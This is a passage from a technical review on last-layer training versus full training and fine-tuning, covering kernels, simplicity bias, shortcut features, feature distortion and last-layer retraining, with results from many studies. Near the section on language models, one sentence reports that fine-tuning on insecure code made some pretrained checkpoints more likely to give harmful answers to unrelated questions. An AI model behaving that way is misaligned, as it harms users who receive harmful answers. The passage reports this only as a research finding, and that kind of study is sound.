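The CK, which corresponds to last-layer training, matched or beat the NTK. When the training data included shifted and mirrored copies of the images, its lead grew to 0.9, 2.7 and 1.1 percentage points for the three architectures. Lee and colleagues found the same tendency on CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST and a set of small regression problems. They recommend trying the CK first, since it also needs only about half the memory and computation.

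This counts against a simple reading of Yang and Salman's claim. If classifying photographs takes complex features, and full training learns those better, the NTK should have performed better. The result came from how each kernel divides its weight among features, not from learning speed, because Lee and colleagues solved each regression exactly and tuned the regularization separately for each kernel.

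The most useful features of these images may be fairly simple, as Bietti and Bach suggested when the CK also did better on digits and clothing. Or photographs may be hard for reasons that degree does not capture. Accuracy alone can't show which explanation is right. An infinitely wide frozen layer avoids the capacity limits of a finite one, so the result does not show that last-layer training at ordinary widths would do as well.

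The comparison with ordinary networks depends on the architecture, as Geiger and colleagues also found. The fully connected network was much less accurate than both kernels, but most of that gap came from its random starting weights. Averaging the outputs of 64 such networks raised accuracy to 58.1%, about the same as the NTK's. A single convolutional network that averages over positions was more accurate than both kernels.

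With a larger learning rate, a penalty on large weights, early stopping and altered copies of the images, the ordinary networks reached 69.4%, 85.6% and 86.7%. The best kernels, also using altered copies, reached 62.4%, 73.2% and 84.8%. Several of these techniques take a network out of the lazy regime, so the results suggest that much of the benefit of full training on images comes from effects that the theory comparing the CK with the NTK does not cover.

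### Coarse and fine detail

"Frequency" has two meanings in this literature. The frequency of an image pattern is how rapidly brightness changes across the picture, so the shading of a sky has low frequency and the texture of fur has high frequency. The frequency of a function is how rapidly its output goes up and down as the input changes, so a smooth function has low frequency. The two can differ, since a network's output can change smoothly with the strength of a fine texture.

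Refinetti and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which networks learned the low frequencies of the target function first. A similar prediction for image frequencies follows from the kernels, but for a different reason. In the approximation by Karkada and colleagues described earlier, a feature's eigenvalue rises with the variance of the data along the directions it uses. Photographs vary much more in their coarse patterns than in their fine detail, so a kernel should learn a function of coarse patterns sooner than a function of the same degree that uses fine detail.

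Whitening the images changes this balance by rescaling the data so that all directions have equal variance, which strengthens fine detail. Lee and colleagues found that complete whitening reduced accuracy, but partial whitening raised it. For the convolutional architecture that averages over positions, partial whitening raised accuracy from 78.0% to 83.5% with the CK and from 77.0% to 83.2% with the NTK. Changing the balance between coarse and fine detail thus had a much larger effect than switching between the two kernels.

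### How the kernel changes during training

Once a network leaves the lazy regime, its NTK changes. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tested when this change becomes useful. They trained a ResNet-20 normally on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 up to a chosen point, then fixed the NTK and finished training as if the network were lazy.

Freezing the kernel after only three or four passes through the data reduced the final error to at most a third of what the initial NTK gave. Freezing it after 30 to 90 passes matched the result of ordinary training for all 200 passes. The kernel changed very fast during the first few passes, then at a slow, steady rate.

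In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) disputed that training has a fast stage followed by a slow one. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, extracted its neural tangent kernel (NTK) at many points during training, and measured how well each kernel could classify the images. Plotted against training time on log-log axes, the kernel's error fell along a nearly straight line for most of training.

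The two results conflict less than they appear to. A straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes means that each doubling of training time reduces the error by the same proportion. The error falls by the same proportion from the first pass to the second as from the 16th to the 32nd, so on an ordinary scale most of the improvement seems to happen at the start. The experiments also used different networks and learning rates.

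Vyas and colleagues found that for about the first 140 steps, or half a pass through the data, the kernel hardly changed and the network behaved much like its initial NTK. The lazy theory therefore described only the beginning of training.

The main measurement was how fast the error falls as the training set grows. If the error is proportional to n^(−b) for n training examples, a larger b means extra data helps more.

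| Method | b | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| NTK of the actual network at the start | 0.185 | about 42 times as much |
| NTK of an infinitely wide network | 0.213 | about 26 times as much |
| ordinary full training | 0.307 | about 10 times as much |

All three used the same training settings, with a learning rate low enough for the kernels to converge, so the network's advantage did not depend on an unusually high rate. The network kept this advantage at widths from 16 to 1,024 channels. But with 4,000 training images, widening the network first reduced its error and then increased it, as its behaviour approached that of the infinite NTK.

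The learned kernel also kept improving with more data. Vyas and colleagues took kernels from networks trained on between about a thousand and a million images, then fitted each kernel to 500 images. Kernels from networks trained on more images had lower error. This may also explain why Göring and colleagues found little difference between a network and its NTK on CIFAR-10 below about 10,000 examples, since an advantage that grows with the dataset can be hard to see when the dataset is small.

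Neither study included the CK or measured the complexity of the features learned. They show that changing the hidden layers helps on photographs, but not that it helps most with complex features.

### What a readout can find before and after training

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) fitted a linear readout to an untrained network, which amounts to training only the last layer on top of random frozen layers. They tested which properties of an image the readout could recover. Each image showed a single object whose colour, shape and texture varied independently. None of these properties has a known degree, so complexity here means how hard a property is to read out linearly.

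Colour was the easiest feature for the readout to identify, followed by shape and then texture. The readout identified colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. A second dataset used large letters made of many small copies of another letter. The readout identified both the large and the small letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance. With an untrained ResNet-50, accuracy on these letters was about 25%.

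Accuracy fell in AlexNet's later, fully connected layers, even though these were also random. One reason may be that Hermann and Lampinen made those layers very narrow, with as few as 29 units. They describe the effect of width as an open question.

They then trained all the layers to recognize one property and fitted new readouts. That property became easier to recover, unless it could already be recovered perfectly. The other two became harder to recover, though not impossible.

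When two properties both predicted the label perfectly, fully trained networks relied more on the one that had been easier to recover from the untrained network, and so easier for last-layer training to learn. They relied on colour more than shape, and on shape more than texture. In AlexNet, the less-used property sometimes became harder to recover than before training. Similarly, Shah and colleagues' networks relied on the digits and not on the photographs.

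Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks on 32-bit inputs containing an easy, linear feature and a harder one that required combining bits. The harder feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did. The easy feature sometimes suppressed the harder one even when the easy feature predicted the label less well.

### Simple features take up more of the hidden layer

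When two features predict the same label, a network can learn one and ignore the other. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) prevented this by giving each feature its own output, so the network had to learn both. In one experiment, a four-layer network received 32 bits. The easy output was the value of one bit, and the hard output was the parity of four others. Measured by degree, their complexities are 1 and 4.

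The network learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one, a parity, later. It eventually computed both perfectly on new inputs, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. That share kept growing while the network was learning the parity, long after the easy output was correct.

Learning order explains part of this gap. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the parity first and added the easy feature later, the gap narrowed but did not close. The rest seems to arise because a network can compute the parity from various intermediate combinations of the four bits, which also produce variation in the hidden layer. When they counted all the variation due to those bits, the gap disappeared, but only in networks that had learned the parity first.

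The variation due to a feature also affects how quickly a new readout can learn it. Let u be a feature that is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the rest, and let h be the hidden units' outputs with their averages subtracted. The amount of variation in h that u explains is

|average of u(x) h(x)|²

If a feature u is an eigenfunction of the CK computed from a network's hidden units, its eigenvalue is the amount of variation in those units that it explains. If one such feature explains ten times as much variation as another, a new readout learns it ten times as fast. So after full training, a new readout may relearn a simple feature much faster than a more complex one, even though the hidden layer contains both.

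Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in image networks and transformers. The strength of the bias depended on the combination of architecture, optimizer and task, and in some cases the complex feature took up more of the hidden layer than the simple one.

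## Last-layer training on a pretrained network

Linear probing means training only the last layer of a pretrained network, while fine-tuning starts from the same pretrained weights and trains every layer.

A feature's degree as a polynomial in the raw input poorly predicts how hard it is for a linear probe to learn. The product of four bits has degree 4, but a pretrained network that already computes it may represent it as a single direction in its last hidden layer. The probe can then use it as easily as a single bit. How easily the probe learns a feature depends on how much of the hidden layer's variation that feature explains after pretraining.

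### Two features of unequal size

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) give realistic sizes for such features in *Representation biases*. In their earlier experiment with one easy and one hard output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variation in the last hidden layer, and the hard one explained about 5%.

Suppose two features have sizes 0.5 and 0.05 and lie in perpendicular directions of the frozen layer, so that their sizes are their eigenvalues. By the formula (1 − 2aL)^t, with a learning rate of 0.5, each step multiplies the error on the large feature by 0.5 and the error on the small one by 0.95. After ten steps, 0.1% of the error on the large feature remains, compared with 60% for the small one.

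This calculation doesn't depend on which feature is simpler in the raw input. If pretraining had made the product of four bits the large feature and a single bit the small one, the readout would learn the product first. On random frozen ReLU units, it learned the single bit first.

The sizes of the features also determine how much the readout relies on each when both predict every label. When the readout starts from zero, the large feature contributes 91% of its prediction and the small one 9%.

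Fine-tuning can undo some of this. Take the linear network from the section on shortcuts, where a strong input, 3y, and a weak input, y, both predict the label y. Let the strong input stand for the simple feature and the weak one for the complex feature. Suppose pretraining set the hidden weights so that the complex feature has size 0.5 and the simple one 0.05. The simple feature then supplies

- 9% of the prediction after linear probing
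- 44% after fine-tuning from a readout of zero
- 9% after linear probing followed by fine-tuning

During fine-tuning, the simple feature's stronger input signal makes its weights grow faster, which offsets much of the emphasis from pretraining. If the last layer has already fitted the data, no error is left to drive this growth.

### Fine-tuning distorts pretrained features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared training only the last layer with training the whole network, using pretrained image networks, in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They tested each network on new images like its training data (in distribution) and on images of a different kind (out of distribution). The table gives average accuracy over six training datasets and ten out-of-distribution test sets.

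| Procedure | In distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The gap was largest for networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same objects, where linear probing scored 79.7% and fine-tuning 55.5%. Fine-tuning did better on only two of the ten test sets, both of which closely resemble the training data.

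For example, let the target be x1 + x2, and suppose the pretrained network has one hidden unit that already computes this sum. Suppose also that x2 is zero in every training example.

1. Linear probing raises the readout weight from 0 to 1. The network now computes x1 + x2, which is correct everywhere.
2. Fine-tuning raises the readout weight and the hidden weight on x1 together until their product is 1. They end at about 0.79 and 1.27.
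3. The hidden weight on x2 receives no gradient, because x2 is always zero, and stays at 1.
4. The fine-tuned network therefore computes x1 + 0.79x2. It fits the training data perfectly but is wrong whenever x2 is not zero.

Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. In general, fine-tuning changes the features only along directions that the training inputs contain, and the readout adapts to the changed features. For two-layer linear networks, they proved that as the pretrained features approach perfect ones, linear probing's out-of-distribution error becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's. This holds throughout training, so stopping early doesn't solve the problem. Even when they chose the stopping point and learning rate using out-of-distribution results, fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for probing.

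Fitting the readout first largely prevents the distortion, since the hidden layers then have little error to correct. On a set of animal images, this reduced the movement of the hidden features by a factor of nearly 20. The theory also predicts that fine-tuning moves the features of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones. The features of familiar images did move more, but only by 13%, which is fairly weak support for the mechanism in deep networks.

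Kumar and colleagues assume good pretrained features. With features from an older pretraining method, fine-tuning could do better than training only the last layer, even out of distribution. If the features are imperfect, fine-tuning has an advantage on in-distribution data because it can correct them. The experiments did not measure feature complexity, so they don't show whether fine-tuning favours simple or complex features.

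### Which procedure relies on the shortcut

Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) made that comparison in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, using a ten-class version of the images that pair a handwritten digit with a photograph. The photograph determined the label, and the digit matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. As before, the digit is the simple feature because it needs a less complicated boundary.

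The network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet photographs. The next table gives its accuracy on test images that paired digits and photographs at random, with the photographs taken from a different dataset. A network that used only the digit would score about 10%.

| Procedure | 95% match | 99% match | 100% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear probing | 79.1% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| fine-tuning | 60.2% | 36.3% | 27.0% |
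| probing, then fine-tuning | 84.2% | 78.1% | 75.5% |
| full training from random weights | 18.2% | 12.0% | 10.6% |

Last-layer training relied on the complex feature far more than full training did, even when the digit predicted every label. With random frozen layers, the theory and most of the experiments showed the opposite. The difference probably arose because pretraining on photographs had already made the features of photographs prominent, as in the worked example. A network pretrained on digits might well reverse the result, but Trivedi and colleagues did not test one.

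Fine-tuning after probing raised accuracy from 79.1% to 84.2% when the digit was wrong in 5% of the images, presumably because training on these exceptions improved the hidden layers' features of the photographs. When the digit was a perfect or nearly perfect shortcut, fine-tuning slightly increased reliance on it.

Probing before fine-tuning doesn't help if the probe has learned to rely on the shortcut, because little error then remains from which the network can learn the complex feature. Trivedi and colleagues therefore made the probe's task harder, for example by perturbing the frozen features during training. On the paired images, this raised accuracy by at least 2 percentage points over ordinary probing followed by fine-tuning. The gains on real datasets were small or absent, except on CIFAR-10.

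### How pretraining shapes the bias of fine-tuning

In the toy models so far, pretraining has already produced the features the new task needs. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) analyse the case where the two tasks share only some features.

The model is a diagonal linear network, in which each input has its own hidden units. An input's coefficient is therefore a hidden weight times a readout weight, or the difference of two such products if coefficients can be negative. All the features have degree 1, so the relevant measure of complexity is the number of inputs a function uses.

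Suppose pretraining gave an input the coefficient p, and fine-tuning gives it a new coefficient β. Many sets of new coefficients may fit a small dataset. Anguita and colleagues proved that fine-tuning finds the set with the smallest total penalty, and that the penalty depends on both p and the initial weights. It has three simple limits:

| Behaviour in fine-tuning | Penalty for each input | What it favours |
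|---|---|---|
| lazy, depends on pretraining | β² / \|p\| | inputs that pretraining used, without a preference for few of them |
| lazy, ignores pretraining | β² | small weights spread over many inputs |
| rich, ignores pretraining | \|β\| | a few inputs, whether or not pretraining used them |

The penalty in the top row also describes linear probing in this network if pretraining started from small, balanced weights. Pretraining then leaves each hidden weight at about √|p|. To produce the coefficient β, the readout weight must be β/√|p|. Linear probing trains only the readout weights, and training them from zero keeps the sum of their squares as small as possible.

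A network can't have both preferences at full strength. Suppose the penalty grows like |β|^r and shrinks like 1/|p|^q. The theory gives r between 1 and 2, where 1 is the strongest preference for few inputs, and q between 0 and 1, where 1 is the strongest reliance on pretraining. But r − q must be at least 1, so full reliance on pretraining (q = 1) forces r = 2, which removes the preference for few inputs.

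Fine-tuning can also fall between these limits, where it reuses pretrained features but can narrow them to a smaller set. Starting pretraining with smaller weights in the earlier layers than in the later ones moves the network towards this behavior. This helps fine-tuning when the new task needs only a few of the pretrained features, but makes it less accurate when the task needs all of them and pretraining learned them perfectly.

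Anguita and colleagues tested these ideas on a ResNet-18 pretrained on 98 classes of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on the other two, across fifty random choices of classes. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers improved generalization, while larger initial weights throughout the network reduced it. The results agree with the theory only qualitatively, since the number of shared features in these images is unknown and accuracy didn't always improve steadily as the initial weights got smaller.

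### What language models inherit from pretraining

Two networks can perform equally well in pretraining and still fine-tune very differently. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in their random initial weights and the order of their data. The training text stated relations among 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never gave their coordinates.

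Yang and Park then fine-tuned every network to compute the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test examples mixed the two groups. Most of the networks fitted examples like those used in fine-tuning well, with a median accuracy of 89%. Their accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 7% to 50%, even though their final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another.

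The hidden layers caused much of this difference. Yang and Park trained two poor networks to imitate the hidden features of one of the best, and continued this during fine-tuning. The poor networks' accuracy on mixed examples rose to 28% and 27%, but remained at about 7% when they were trained to imitate the better network's outputs instead.

In another experiment, closer to last-layer training, Yang and Park penalized changes to the hidden features during fine-tuning, so the networks had to rely mainly on their pretrained features. Networks with good features still learned the task and generalized to mixed cities, but those with poor features no longer fitted even the familiar examples well. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the networks with poor features had fitted these examples by changing their features, which hid the difference between the two groups.

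The imitation result also held in two real language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. In Pythia-160M, copying features from a strong pretraining run into a weak one raised the score on a test of combining two facts to 40.3%, compared with 25.6% in a control. Only features from deep layers had this effect.

What a model inherits from pretraining can also change during a single pretraining run. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes applying the same fine-tuning to copies of a model saved at different times in the run. One test used insecure code, because fine-tuning on such code can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. It made some copies more likely to choose harmful answers and others slightly less likely, and the direction switched repeatedly during pretraining.

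For language models, a common substitute for degree is how easy a feature is to extract from the pretrained model. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) describes experiments in which ease of extraction affected how much fine-tuning data a model needed before it relied on the right feature instead of a misleading one. Cruz, Pona and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), where they fine-tuned models with rewards instead of labelled answers. The final models were more likely to use features that were easier to extract after pretraining. These experiments trained more than the last layer, so pretraining has an influence even when the features are not frozen.

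### Replacing the readout of a biased network

A network that relies on a shortcut, called the spurious feature, may still have learned the feature that determines the label, called the core feature. Researchers test this with last-layer retraining. They train the whole network on data in which the spurious feature predicts the label, then discard the last layer and fit a new one on balanced data, in which it no longer does.

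*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) studied networks that classified birds as landbirds or waterbirds. In the training images, 95% of the birds appeared on the matching background. Neither the bird feature nor the background feature has a known degree, so the experiment can test which one the network uses but can't precisely measure their complexity.

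A network trained on these images scored 73.8% on the hardest combination of bird and background. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it scored 93.7% on the harder kind of bird, close to the 94.7% scored by a network trained on balanced data. A network trained without any mismatched backgrounds scored only 38.4% on the hardest combination, but 94% on the grey images. The networks had kept the features needed to recognize birds but gave the backgrounds too much weight.

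Fitting a new readout on balanced data corrected much of this. The next table covers four datasets with known shortcuts. The worst group is the combination of label and shortcut with the lowest accuracy.

| Task and shortcut | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kind of bird; background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| hair colour; gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
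| relation between sentences; negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| toxic comments; mentions of identity | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Average accuracy fell because it weights the groups by how common they are in the training data, where the shortcut usually helps.

All these networks started from pretrained weights, so they may have had useful core features before training on the biased data. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained networks without pretraining, on images that paired an easy digit with a harder picture. When the digit matched the label 95% or 99% of the time, a new last layer could recover the harder feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. When the digit always matched, recovery still worked well if the harder picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck.

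Retraining only the last layer can't always change which features a network relies on as much as full training can. When shape and texture conflicted, one ImageNet network classified images by shape only 21.4% of the time and by texture otherwise. Retraining its last layer on images without their usual textures raised the shape figure to 34.0%, while full training on those images gave 81.4%.

### Why the core feature survives

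Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, tracked the core feature and the shortcut during training on random bits, measuring each feature's complexity by its degree. In one experiment, they trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units. The core feature was the parity of ten bits, and the shortcut was the parity of four other bits, with the two parities agreeing 90% of the time.

The shortcut has the lower degree, so the network learns it first. If the shortcut agrees with the label in a share λ of the examples, the signal left for the core feature is

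4λ(1 − λ)

of its original size. The formula gives 36% for λ = 0.9 and agrees with the earlier calculation for fixed kernels. A simpler shortcut does more damage because the network learns it sooner, so the slowdown starts earlier. But shortcuts nearly as complex as the core feature also slowed learning.

With fresh data at every step, the network eventually learned the core feature, even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time. It did so mostly with different hidden units from the ones that had learned the shortcut. Those units kept the shortcut, and their readout weights stayed large when λ was high.

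Qiu and colleagues explain this with a model that has a score c for the core feature and a score s for the shortcut. The model adds the scores when the features agree and subtracts one from the other when they disagree. For λ = 0.9, minimizing the usual classification loss gives s ≈ 2.2 when c is zero and s ≈ 1.1 when c is very large. On balanced data, the best s is zero. Training a new readout on balanced data therefore reduces the weights on the shortcut's units and leaves the core feature's units in use. This helps most early in training, when c can still be smaller than s. The explanation assumes that the two features use separate units, which Qiu and colleagues observed but did not prove.

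The network sometimes starts learning the core feature before it has finished learning the shortcut. When the shortcut was a 7-term staircase and the core feature was a 14-term staircase, the network learned parts of both at the same time. Some methods for correcting shortcuts use an early copy of the network to find examples where the shortcut fails. These methods did badly in this case because the early copy had already learned some of the core feature.

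### What a perfect shortcut leaves unlearned

When the shortcut has no exceptions, the network may learn only as much of the complex feature as the task requires. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) uses a task that separates the required part from the rest. Each photograph was labelled as an automobile, truck, cat or dog. One digit always appeared with automobiles or cats, and another with trucks or dogs.

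The digit narrowed the answer to two classes, so the network only had to tell whether the photograph showed a vehicle or an animal. When Du paired photographs of dogs with the digit for automobiles and cats, the network classified them as cats in 99% of cases.

Du then retrained the last layer on data with random pairings:

| Network | Accuracy on four classes | Vehicle or animal correct |
|---|---|---|
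| trained with the perfect shortcut | 49.2% | 96.8% |
| same network, new readout | 68.1% | 97.6% |
| trained on photographs alone | 87.8% | 98.3% |

The new readout closed about half of the gap to a network trained on photographs alone. The pretrained network had learned the coarse distinction almost perfectly because the labels required it, but had only partly learned the finer ones. Du suggests that information about the finer distinctions may disappear in the intermediate layers. The network may also never have learned to compute them, because the digit left no error for them to reduce.

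This result is consistent with Kirichenko and colleagues' success on the bird images with a perfect shortcut. Their network had learned features for recognizing birds from ImageNet before the shortcut appeared, so retraining the last layer only had to give those features more weight.

### Balanced data does most of the work

Last-layer training alone does not prevent reliance on shortcuts, even with good frozen features. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions, a readout trained to maximize the margin uses a correlated feature as well as the right feature, even when the right feature alone can separate the classes.

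In some earlier experiments, retraining the last layer improved accuracy on the worst group even when the new data contained the same shortcut as the old. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested this on image networks and BERT, a language model. They varied the balance of the data separately for full training and for retraining, and kept the amount of data constant.

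Retraining gave significant gains only when its data were more balanced than the data used for full training. When its data were less balanced, retraining lowered the worst group's accuracy. Retrained networks were about as accurate as networks fully trained on data with the same balance. Hill and colleagues attribute the earlier gains to better-balanced data, methods that gave more weight to examples the network got wrong, and starting networks that a poor balancing method had made worse.

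Qiu and colleagues did see an improvement when they retrained on the original, unbalanced data, but they used a strong penalty that pushes most readout weights to zero. Hill and colleagues used no explicit penalty, which may account for the difference. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert found that retraining on balanced medical data could improve accuracy for the worst group but left the networks susceptible to shortcuts (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, 2023).
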